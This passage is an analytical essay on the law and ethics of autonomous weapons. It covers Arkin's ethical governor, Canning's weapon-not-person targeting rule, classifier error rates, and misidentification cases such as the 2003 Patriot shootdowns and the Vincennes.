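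The design also lets an operator stop an attack immediately and alone. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, can together force an attack that the governor has blocked, but only after the operator has read and acknowledged each violation. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Few governments would probably agree to notify international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

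A typed name proves that somebody accepted the blame, but it doesn't prove that he could foresee what the robot would do. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They defend killer robots within just war theory, without adding up the lives saved and lost. Arkin, by contrast, defends them mostly on the grounds that he expects fewer civilian deaths overall. That is a good reason to want such robots, but a lower total doesn't answer the complaint of a civilian whom a robot kills by mistake.

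### What the tests covered

Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation. The team's 2009 report calls accurate target identification a "major assumption" of the research. The tests therefore show that the software can apply a few rules correctly to facts it has been given, but not that a robot could establish those facts in a real village.

The test of the advisor was smaller still. A member of the team played an untrained user in two scenarios. One was the cemetery, and the other came from a video in which an American helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb and was then ordered to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both. It gave its advice before the mission, so the software did not have to recognise a wounded man from the air. The software was only partly finished, and the team was still studying whether it made users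 follow the law more closely.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin called the work "baby-steps" and said that it offered nothing an army could field. He supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met international standards, but considered a permanent ban premature. In his chapter in UNODA (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, he estimated that battlefield use of ethical software was "likely a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037.

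### What the law requires of the weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that existing law does not ban a robot like Arkin's or require a person to choose each target. The ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering concerns what a weapon does to its victim, so a lawful bullet stays lawful when software chooses the target. The ban on indiscriminate weapons covers weapons that cannot be aimed at a lawful target in any setting they are meant for. By this standard, Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were not indiscriminate weapons in 1991 because they could hit troops in open desert, although firing them at cities was illegal.

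Their conditions are demanding, though. A weapon meant to attack people in cities must be able to tell fighters from civilians, or it is unlawful no matter how people use it. Like Cherry and Johnson, they would allow a weapon without this ability where there are no civilians, but they add that its users must be able to keep it in such places. Users must also switch on any sensor that would help to distinguish civilians when civilians may be present. Arkin's standard is thus partly a legal requirement already, but the law does not specify how often the machine may be wrong.

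Schmitt and Thurnher add that the law can't demand more of an autonomous weapon than of one that a person operates. The ICRC rejects that comparison because people, not machines, have to apply the law. Even if Schmitt and Thurnher are right, their optimism about sensors is better justified for vehicles than for people. They point out that sensors can detect an object's shape, size, speed, engine type, material and radio signals, which would help to recognise a tank. They also expect software that recognises individuals, which might find a known commander but would reveal little about a stranger with a rifle. In a footnote they quote Sharkey, who thought in 2011 that machines could tell that "something resembles a human, but little else". Machines have since become much better at recognising human shapes, but shape doesn't distinguish civilians from fighters.

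### Speed, jamming and staff

Military writers often add that armed forces will have no choice. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that one Predator drone needs at least 55 people to operate it. An enemy can jam the link to a remotely controlled weapon, and future fighting may be too fast for its operators. Schmitt and Thurnher expect these pressures to end the American practice of keeping a person in the loop for lethal decisions.

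In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that a force that finds and attacks its targets faster can end a war sooner and with fewer deaths on both sides. He adds that software doesn't get tired, hungry or vengeful, and that the United States can't give up autonomous weapons while Russia and China develop them. Beldon likewise thinks that Britain would invite disaster by ignoring autonomy.

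These are good arguments for autonomous weapons in general but weaker ones for weapons that attack people. A robot that loses contact with its operator could keep attacking tanks and launchers, as Canning's rule allows, without firing on people. An incoming missile may leave no time for human approval, but a person on foot usually leaves more time. The staffing argument is stronger, because Canning's rule saves few operators when the enemy is infantry.

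Deptula's case also conflicts with Arkin's. Arkin's robot is safer for civilians because it can wait, but Deptula wants to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. As Deptula points out, a drone circling high above one man might do both, since it can watch him for hours and then strike within seconds, whereas a ground robot in a firefight can't. Deptula also claims that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate, because they can select targets. That doesn't follow, since a weapon can select the wrong ones. His example of dropping inert bombs on Iraqi air defences shows how precise weapons can reduce damage, but people had chosen those targets.

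### Facts the governor can't check

The most serious weakness of Arkin's design is that the governor depends on accurate information from its sensors. If the sensors misidentify a farmer as a fighter, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still permit the attack. Sparrow similarly argues in *Robots and respect* that building "ethical robots" would not make up for a poor ability to tell targets apart.

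Small error rates matter a great deal when most people nearby are civilians. Suppose, for illustration, that a street holds 10 fighters and 190 civilians, and that software labels 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians as enemies. It will label nine fighters and nine or ten civilians, so about half of the people it labels as enemies will be civilians. Raising the certainty threshold may spare some civilians, but the robot will then miss more fighters, which gives a commander under pressure a reason to lower the threshold again.

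Under the firing condition, a forbidding constraint blocks an attack only if the governor has the facts that trigger it. If the sensors fail to detect that a man is surrendering, the rule against attacking him has no effect. Programmers could instead require evidence that he is not surrendering. That would be safer, but a robot can rarely get such evidence about someone lying behind a wall, so it would seldom fire.

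Arkin accepts that identifying fighters and recognising people who are out of the fight are unsolved problems, but he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to solving them. He may be right, though solving them would not answer the argument from dignity. Until these problems are solved, he would confine these robots to narrow tasks. He has suggested clearing rooms, fighting snipers, guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and fighting in high-intensity wars between states where few civilians are present.

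These tasks differ a lot in difficulty. In a closed border zone, a person's location is already strong evidence of who he is, and a sniper reveals himself by firing. Clearing a room is much harder because a family may be inside.

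## Can attacking a weapon be separated from attacking the person using it?

Canning's rule, the ICRC's proposed ban and the Pentagon's exemption for materiel targets all depend on whether aiming at a weapon differs from aiming at its user. The difference is obvious when the target is a drone with no one aboard, but very small when it is a rifle that someone is holding. Arkin's view doesn't depend on this distinction, because he would let a machine attack people.

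### From an empty drone to a rifle in someone's hands

A drone has nobody aboard, and its operator may be many kilometres away. If a machine shoots it down, the only people at risk are those underneath, who could be harmed by the falling wreckage or any bomb it still carries.

An unattended rocket launcher is almost as simple a case, except that crews come back to reload. A launcher that had no one near it when the robot found it might have three people working on it when the missile arrives.

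A drone's operator needs a radio link, so an attacker may target the antenna. The existing weapon closest to one designed for this is Israel's Harpy, which Saxon describes as a missile that patrols a large area, detects enemy radars and destroys them. The last human decision is to launch it. The manufacturer told Saxon that a person always takes part in acquiring targets, but its promotional material describes the missile as finding and attacking radars autonomously. Sharkey calls the Harpy's ability to pick out radars a "weak form of discrimination". A missile can detect from a signal that a transmitter is on, but not whether it is on a bare hill or the roof of a family's house. The danger to the operator depends on his distance from the antenna. If he is in a cellar, connected by cable to an antenna a hundred metres away, he will probably live, but if the antenna is part of the controller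 in his hands, a missile that follows the signal will hit him.

An attack on a tank or warship will probably kill some of the crew, unless it only disables the engine or the gun. Some people aboard may not be lawful targets. Sharkey (2009) points out in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that an attack on a warship may unavoidably kill chaplains and medical staff. Almost anything powerful enough to destroy a rifle will kill or maim the person holding it.

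Arkin would let a machine attack all five targets, and the rifleman himself, if it identified them well enough and broke no other rule. The other three views differ:

| Target | Who is likely to die | Canning | The Pentagon's directive | The ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed drone | Nobody, unless wreckage hits someone | Machine may attack | No senior review in supervised defence | Machine may attack, within limits |
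| Unattended launcher | Nobody, unless the crew returns | Machine may attack | Senior review if the machine hunts for it | Machine may attack, within limits |
| Remote operator's antenna | Perhaps the operator, and anyone in the building | Machine may attack | Senior review to hunt and destroy it, none to jam it | Only a plainly military antenna with no civilians near |
| Crewed tank or ship | Some or all of the crew | Machine may attack | No senior review in supervised defence | Machine may attack, within limits |
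| Rifle in a soldier's hands | The soldier | Machine may attack the rifle, not the soldier | Senior review, unless "materiel" covers the rifle | Probably forbidden |

Like Canning, a German army position paper cited in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by Maya Brehm, puts crewed vehicles on the permitted side. The German paper raises particular concerns about autonomous weapons meant mainly for use against people, but excludes those meant mainly for use against objects, including tanks and ships.

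The ICRC's entry for the rifle says "probably" because a ban on targeting people has to define what counts as targeting them. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) explain in *Machines not targeting people* that Article 36's version of the ban covers weapons designed or used to sense an encoded representation of a person. It leaves vehicles and buildings with people inside to other rules. A weapon that searches for the shape of a rifle doesn't strictly sense people, though its users know that someone will be carrying most of the rifles it finds. The word "used" in both organisations' wording would probably cover such a weapon, but a treaty would do better to mention such weapons explicitly.

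### What Major Burton's remark does and doesn't settle

Canning quotes Major Craig Burton, a US Air Force lawyer at a military law school, who says that forces may target only people and objects that are military objectives, though other things may be destroyed as collateral damage. Burton concludes that in many situations forces could target the gun, the person holding it or both, and that "legally there's no difference".

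In an ordinary firefight, an enemy soldier and his rifle are both lawful targets, and nobody has to establish afterwards whether the shot was meant for the soldier or the rifle. The soldier's death doesn't count in the proportionality judgment, because only harm to civilians and civilian property does.

The remark helps Canning less than he seems to think. It supports his claim that a machine may lawfully attack guns, but it also means that the law of targeting doesn't treat attacking a gun as a lesser step than attacking the person using it. The argument for letting machines attack only the gun therefore needs another basis, such as doubts about what machines can recognise or a moral objection to machines that kill people.

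Burton also said "in many situations", which leaves important exceptions. A soldier may raise his hands to surrender while his rifle still hangs from his neck. Larkin's shepherd carries a rifle to guard his flock. Sharkey imagines children whom fighters have forced to carry empty rifles. In each case the law protects the person, and whether the weapon is a lawful target depends partly on who has it and why.

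According to Brehm's note, forces may attack members of a state's armed forces, members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat role, and civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. She argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to place its holder in any of these groups, even with data on his clothing, gestures and location. A robot that aims at rifles therefore still has to determine whether the people carrying them may be attacked, which Canning's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

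Tanks cause much less trouble here, since few civilians drive one. Recognising the tank answers most of the question about its crew.

### The death that counts as incidental

In 2007, The Register objected that Canning's rule would let a robot choose an AK-47 as its target and destroy it without asking anyone. If the man holding it died, the article said, his death would be collateral damage and the robot would be "in the clear". The article misreads Canning's rule elsewhere, but this objection doesn't depend on the misreading, because his tables let a machine attack a weapon whose holder is also a lawful target.

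Calling an enemy soldier's death collateral damage is legally wrong, and nobody would need the label to escape punishment, because killing him was lawful anyway. But the label does get around Canning's own promise that people will decide whether to target people. A soldier who is firing holds his rifle against his shoulder, directly in front of his face and chest. A robot programmed to aim at the rifle would therefore kill about as many soldiers as one programmed to aim at soldiers, and no operator would have chosen any of them as targets.

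A defender of the rule can appeal to the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it. Sharkey traces this idea to Thomas Aquinas's doctrine of double effect, which can excuse the killing of innocent people in war if the attacker did not intend it. The doctrine works fairly well for a technician who happens to be near a launcher, but with the rifleman it runs into what philosophers call the problem of closeness. The shot that breaks the rifle goes on into his body, and it's hard to believe that anyone intended only to break the rifle.

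One way to test whether an attack on a weapon is separate from an attack on its user is to ask what the attacker would change if he wanted to kill the user. If he were attacking the launcher, he would wait for the crew to come back. If he were attacking the rifle with a missile, he would change nothing. If he had sent Canning's imaginary robot, which takes the rifle away and saws it in half, he would need a completely different plan. So whether the two attacks are separate depends on what the robot attacks with as well as what it attacks.

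Canning's rule restricts the target but not the means of attack. Canning and Dabringer come close to restricting the means when they suggest that a heat beam "might" drive a soldier away from the rifle he carries, but they offer this only as an option. If they had barred machines from using lethal force on a weapon in someone's hands, The Register's objection would be much weaker, but the robot would also be much less useful in a firefight.

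### Abandon the weapon and live

Canning replies that the enemy can choose to abandon his weapon and live. This would give soldiers more protection than the law does. A soldier who drops his rifle and runs has not surrendered, and enemy forces may still shoot him, but Canning's robot would let him go. For a civilian who has joined the fighting, the law already requires something close to this, because he regains his protection when he stops taking part.

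Offering a person the chance to leave his weapon before it is attacked helps only if he can accept. He has to hear the warning, understand it, believe it and have time to get clear. A tank crew might manage that. Sailors in the middle of an ocean can't walk away from their ship, and a missile that arrives without warning gives nobody a choice. A conscript may also expect his own officers to shoot him if he drops his rifle.

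The robot must also detect when a man has let go of his rifle and moved far enough away for the robot to destroy the weapon without killing him. That requires it to watch people closely, even though its designers built it to look for weapons.

Only the person using a weapon can choose to abandon it. A family living next to a mortar can't make that choice, and the crew may not care what happens to the family.

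### Civilians around a lawful target

Sparrow (2008) makes this criticism of Canning in *Building a Better WarBot*. He supposes that someone fires a mortar from a hospital car park. The mortar is a weapon and a lawful target, so Canning's rule allows a machine to attack it. But the attack may kill so many patients and staff that it is disproportionate. Sparrow adds that an army unwilling to risk such results would have to severely restrict where it used these robots, which would reduce their military value.

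A rule about types of target can't determine whether an attack is proportionate, because attacking a mortar in a field is proportionate but attacking the same mortar in a car park may not be. Sharkey doubts that software can determine this either. He argues that a programmer couldn't use "excessive", the law's word for the civilian harm it forbids, as a specification, and that nobody has an objective measure for weighing dead civilians against a dead insurgent. He accepts that human commanders don't have one either, but they make the decision and answer for it.

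Canning has a partial answer, since he points out that a robot's weapon needn't be a gun or a missile. A robot that drove into the car park and disabled the mortar by hand would endanger few patients. This works for a slow ground robot with a cooperative target, but not for a missile, which most forces would use against a mortar that was firing at them.

A weapon that attacks only machines can still endanger civilians. Sharkey's example is the BLU-108, an existing American submunition that releases four small warheads, each of which searches for hot objects of a certain height. The warheads find tanks when released over a tank column, but over a civilian area they would destroy buses, cars and lorries. Sharkey concludes that only the judgment of the people who choose where to drop the weapon keeps it within the law.

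In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), Moyes discusses a similar case, a weapon that identifies its targets by the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who means to hit armoured vehicles can't judge proportionality unless he knows that civilian engines also match the profile. Moyes also notes that civilian traffic affects both the expected military advantage and the expected civilian harm. If the weapon strikes one vehicle at random among three military and three civilian ones, it has a one in two chance of hitting a military vehicle. If six more civilian vehicles arrive, that chance falls to one in four, which halves the expected military advantage, and the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle rises from one in two to three in four.

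### A vehicle beside a clinic and a gunner on a hill

Suppose an uncrewed enemy vehicle armed with a machine gun stands 15 metres from a village clinic. Ten patients are in the nearest rooms, and a missile strike on the vehicle would give each of them a one in five chance of dying, so the expected number of civilian deaths is two. Meanwhile, an enemy soldier is firing a machine gun from a bare hillside, with nobody else within a kilometre. A strike on him would kill one lawful target and no civilians.

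Canning's rule would let a machine attack the vehicle by itself but require an operator for an attack on the gunner. The American directive would exempt a supervised defensive weapon from senior review if it fired at the vehicle, but not if it selected the gunner. Both place the stricter requirement on the attack that is less dangerous to civilians. The ICRC would forbid the machine to attack either target, because civilians surround the vehicle and the gunner is a person. Arkin's governor might block the strike on the vehicle and permit the one on the gunner, but only if it had sensible values for civilian harm and its data included the patients behind the wall.

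Whether two expected deaths are excessive depends on what the vehicle is doing. A commander might lawfully order the strike if the vehicle has trapped a platoon and is killing its members, but could hardly justify it if the vehicle has run out of ammunition. Even if the enemy unlawfully parked it there on purpose, the attacker still has to weigh the expected harm to the patients.

Doubt about the target makes the strike harder to justify. Sharkey argues that an attacker should weight the value of a target by the probability that it is there. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the vehicle is a delivery robot bringing medicine, the expected advantage falls by 30 per cent, but the danger to the patients stays the same.

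Canning could fairly reply that his rule adds to the law rather than replacing it, so the commander would still have to keep the robot out of the village or forbid it to fire near buildings. Those limits on where the robot may go or fire would protect the patients. Canning's limit on targets wouldn't help them, but it would protect the gunner, who might be wounded or trying to surrender by the time the robot fires.

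### A rule about who is likely to be there

Much of the dispute would go away if the rule were based on whether people are at risk instead of on the type of target. A machine would be allowed to attack without human approval only when its user had good grounds to expect nobody inside the target or within the warhead's lethal range. This would allow attacks on most drones, isolated launchers and some antennas, but not on rifles, crewed tanks or a vehicle beside a clinic.

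The rule would also stop a ship's gun from firing by itself at a piloted jet, so navies would demand an exception for defence against fast attacks. Canning's robots could not attack crewed tanks and ships, which are much of what he wanted them to disarm. The rule would be stricter than the ICRC's proposal, which allows a machine to attack a tank in an empty desert.

The word "expect" would need careful drafting. Moyes warns, in his podcast discussion with Minor and Sohrabi, that an army could drop leaflets telling civilians to leave and then stop caring whether they had. The user would therefore have to base the expectation on evidence about that place at that time, not just on a warning that people should have heeded.

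Sensors would have to show that people are absent, which is harder than showing that a weapon is present. A thermal camera can find a warm engine, but it can't see through armour or a roof, so it may be unable to tell a remotely driven vehicle from a crewed one. People also have to stay clear until the strike lands. If a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, someone walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover 30 metres before it hits. Moyes points out that a weapon that attacks one thing unless another is near also needs a coded definition of "near". The right distance would depend on the warhead and any walls in the way.

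Engineers could test this by putting people in and around some vehicles, leaving others empty, and counting how often the system missed people who were there. Scores for recognising weapons don't measure this, because a system could identify every launcher correctly and still miss a mechanic standing behind one.

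## Can a machine make a positive identification?

Positive identification requires reasonable certainty about the target, which a machine must derive from sensor readings. How well it can do this depends on how closely the readings correspond to what makes the target lawful, and they correspond much more closely for a missile than for a person.

### What sensors measure

Radar measures how far away an object is and in which direction, and repeated measurements give its speed, altitude and angle of descent. The strength of the echo depends on the object's size, shape and material. Receivers pick up any radio or radar signals the object sends out. Cameras record its shape, and infrared cameras record its heat.

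A ballistic missile can often be identified by its speed and descent, because very little else falls towards a base at several times the speed of sound. It also has no one aboard whose intentions must be judged. Patriot's computers can tell types of missile apart, predict where they will land and display the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends out a coded radio challenge, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment aboard may have failed.

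The same sensors pointed at a man in a market would show his height, his temperature, his clothes, the way he moves and perhaps the outline of something in his hand. But his legal status depends on his conduct, his intentions and whether he is surrendering or wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A sharper camera would show the child more clearly but might not show which of these the child was doing. Watching for another ten minutes might help more, and so might asking someone who lives there.

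Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, draws a related distinction in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) between automated systems, which apply repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data, and autonomous systems, which have to decide under uncertainty in unstructured surroundings. Fixed rules can work well against a missile over a desert, but they work against people only in unusual cases, such as when a soldier is firing a machine gun from a bare hill and the sensors can detect what he is doing.

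### The same classifier in a town and in the sky

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the people or objects it monitors are hostile. A hypothetical classifier flags 95 per cent of hostile people or radar tracks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In a town of 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, about 28 per cent of its flags would be correct. Among 20 incoming radar tracks, of which 18 are hostile, more than 99 per cent would be correct.

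| | Town | Incoming tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20 | 18 |
| Not hostile | 980 | 2 |
| Hostile and flagged | 19 | 17.1 on average |
| Not hostile but flagged | 49 | 0.1 on average |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 99.4% |

In the town the software flags 68 people, and 49 of them are civilians. The general formula, where *h* is the hostile share, *s* is the share of hostile cases that the software catches and *f* is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, is:

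$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{s\,h}{s\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

When *h* is small, *f* matters far more than *s*. If the software still caught the same 19 fighters in the town, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 5,000 for 99 per cent of its flags to be correct.

The example assumes that every person in the town is either a fighter or a civilian and that the software classifies each of them once. A robot that patrols for a week classifies the same people hundreds of times, and it could be wrong each time. The example also assumes that the error rates are the same in both places. People are harder to classify than missiles, so this understates the software's error rate in the town. Finally, the example treats a flag as a final decision, but an army could use flags to decide where to look next.

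A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If a second sensor with the same error rates examined the 68 flagged people, it would again flag about 18 fighters and only two or three civilians, so 88 per cent of the people flagged twice would be fighters. But two cameras viewing the same farm tool from the same hillside will probably both misidentify it as a rifle, so the second check adds almost nothing.

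### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Over Iraq in 2003, there were far more friendly aircraft for each enemy missile than in the 20-track example. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the imaginary classifier had judged each flight once, it would have flagged about 2,050 friendly flights.

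In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, roughly a thousandth of a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Yet 18 per cent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft, because there were so many friendly flights that could be misidentified. The one in 20,000 isn't the software's error rate, since some flights never came near a Patriot radar and crews may have held fire on other tracks that the software had misclassified.

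The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, as the pilot began his descent. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF, got no answer and fired, killing both men aboard.

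Patriot had measured the Tornado accurately. It analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove. But programmers had written the target profile to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made it broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. With tighter criteria, however, the battery might have ignored a missile that nobody knew Iraq had bought.

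The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and it was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

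On April 2 a Patriot unit in central Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from bombing Baghdad. An American early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system did not match that report to its own track. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations, the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile about to land in the area the unit was defending. The operator switched the launchers to their operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired a few seconds later, killing the pilot.

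Canning's rule would not have prevented either shootdown, because it lets machines attack warplanes as well as missiles. Under the rule, an operator does not have to judge people, but only if the software correctly identifies the kind of machine it has found. At sea or in the air, the worst errors are usually mistaking a crewed machine for an empty one or a friendly machine for an enemy one, and either can kill as many people as mistaking a civilian for a soldier.

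The software was only partly to blame. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The board also recorded a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### A working system on the Vincennes

The Patriot computers misinterpreted good measurements. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the same mistake in 1988. The ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

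The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes the ship's recorded data and the comments of senior officers. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the ship's Aegis system had "performed as designed" and had collected accurate data. He added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people had to make that identification.

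A sailor identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter after his equipment picked up a military IFF code that Iranian F-14s used but the airliner wasn't sending. He had set the equipment to listen to the area around Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. To follow a target, he had to move the setting by hand, so he may have picked up the code from another aircraft there. Another sailor then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though his display would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects data that don't fit. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators couldn't establish whether they had come to believe this independently.

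A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could have attacked whether it was climbing or not. But General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, a machine with perfect readings would still have had to interpret them. The aircraft had taken off 27 minutes after any scheduled airline departure, was flying a few miles off the centre of its air corridor, headed straight for the ship and didn't answer warnings. But it was also climbing and sending a code of the kind airliners use. A programmer could have written one rule that classified the aircraft as hostile from these facts and another that classified it as harmless.

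The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The American military was judging its own officers when it cleared them, so its view of what was reasonable deserves some caution. The recorded altitude is harder to dispute, especially since it made the crew look worse.

### How often soldiers get it wrong

According to CNA, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In these cases, soldiers hit the people they aimed at but were wrong about who those people were. The remaining casualties included bystanders near lawful targets. In Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent.

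CNA describes three of the Afghan cases:

- In Kunar in May 2011, soldiers at an observation post watched four figures apparently digging on a ridge near a position from which fighters had attacked them before. They saw no headscarves, so they took the figures for men, and one seemed to have a weapon on his back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, who were using their headscarves to carry it. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.
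- In February 2010, a sniper shot a man who climbed out of a ditch after a firefight with something in his hand that looked like a weapon. Afghan police who were with the snipers recognised him as a local farmer.
- In Uruzgan that same month, a drone crew watched vehicles for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts told the crew that there were children among the passengers, but the crew didn't pass this on to the troops on the ground. Helicopters attacked and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear.

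The soldiers in Kunar and the pilots in Uruzgan both used clothing as evidence, but the soldiers were wrong and the pilots were right too late. A rule based on either case would have made the other one worse. The police recognised the farmer because they knew him, which no sensor on the sniper's rifle could have measured. CNA also reports that US soldiers killed several people who seemed to be threatening them and later turned out to be mentally ill or impaired. A machine might miss such a condition, as these soldiers did.

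Ramos had a similar experience with his own men. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His sources had agreed, but they may not have been independent, because men who have just heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see an enemy in any movement.

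He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat, because they compute without judging. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story only partly supports his conclusion, because it shows that a person with good information and good training can still be wrong. He also concedes that software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

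None of these figures measures how often soldiers are wrong. "About half" is a share of the casualties, and nobody has counted the times soldiers saw a civilian and correctly held their fire. If soldiers made a million such judgments, a few hundred mistakes would be a low error rate, which might be hard for a machine to match. Human performance can also improve. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan planned operations so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and they studied normal civilian life in an area before acting there. Civilian casualties caused by international forces fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

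### Recognising military vehicles in 2026

Two studies from 2026 suggest that machines can easily identify vehicles on land only when the vehicles look as they did in the training images, even though vehicles ought to be the easy case.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector at the Dutch research institute TNO on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers (which also hide a vehicle from sensors other than ordinary cameras). They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 but isn't the percentage of correct answers, because it combines how well the detector finds an object, names its type and draws a tight box around it.

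The score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The team then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs and trained the detector again on a mixture of edited and original pictures:

| Test photographs | Trained on plain vehicles | Trained with artificial camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
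| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |

The extra training recovered almost half of the loss without lowering the score on plain vehicles. But the score for multi-spectral covers fell slightly, possibly by chance or because the editing software couldn't reproduce their appearance. After the team gave the software 14 real examples and doubled the share of edited pictures, the score on those covers rose to 79.8, while the score for camouflage overall dropped to 64.9. Engineers can prepare a detector for disguises they know about, but an enemy may use one they don't.

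Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicle was still plainly visible in them. The detector mainly had trouble telling one type from another. That is a serious weakness for a weapon, because the seven types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, and in a war between Russia and a NATO country one of those would be friendly. The study doesn't report how often the detector confused the two. It tested only one detector on a small set of pictures from the web, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems.

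The second study, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), tested eight families of publicly available detectors on footage that no public model could have been trained on. A European consortium had filmed people and civilian and military vehicles at a military site in France and near Kongsberg in Norway, in rain and snow and partly behind trees. On 3,316 frames of this footage, the best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on a lenient version of the same measure. On small objects filmed from the air, no detector reached 10 on the stricter version.

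These low scores overstate the problem somewhat. The detectors were trained on civilian pictures, and the consortium expects training on military footage to help a lot. The scoring also lowered a detector's score if it found a tank but left the gun barrel out of the box it drew, which would hardly matter in combat. Armed forces may have better unpublished systems, and the consortium did not test newer models that combine vision and language, leaving them for later work.

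But the task was also much easier than positive identification. The detectors only had to label things "person" or "vehicle", so a tank and a city bus were both simply vehicles, and according to the paper a human operator would still have to judge the threat. The detectors did best at finding people who filled a large part of the picture, where all the unmodified ones scored at least 58 on the stricter measure. So the software was best at finding people, the kind of target for which recognition helps least in deciding whether forces may attack.

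An enemy can also design camouflage to defeat the software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses image editing to restyle a vehicle so that it blends into nearby buildings, grass or trees while keeping its shape. Decoys could cause the opposite error, a false identification, because a good dummy tank has the features that a detector has learned to look for. Neither the Dutch nor the European study included decoys. Destroying a dummy in an empty field only wastes a missile, but the strike could kill civilians if the enemy had put the dummy next to a school.

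### Surrender and wounds

A system that recognises surrender would have to analyse movement over time, because a single frame of a man with his arms half raised could have several explanations. It would also have to keep working until the weapon hits, because a man who was a lawful target when the robot fired may have his hands up two seconds later. Although a bullet can't be redirected, some missiles can be steered away after launch.

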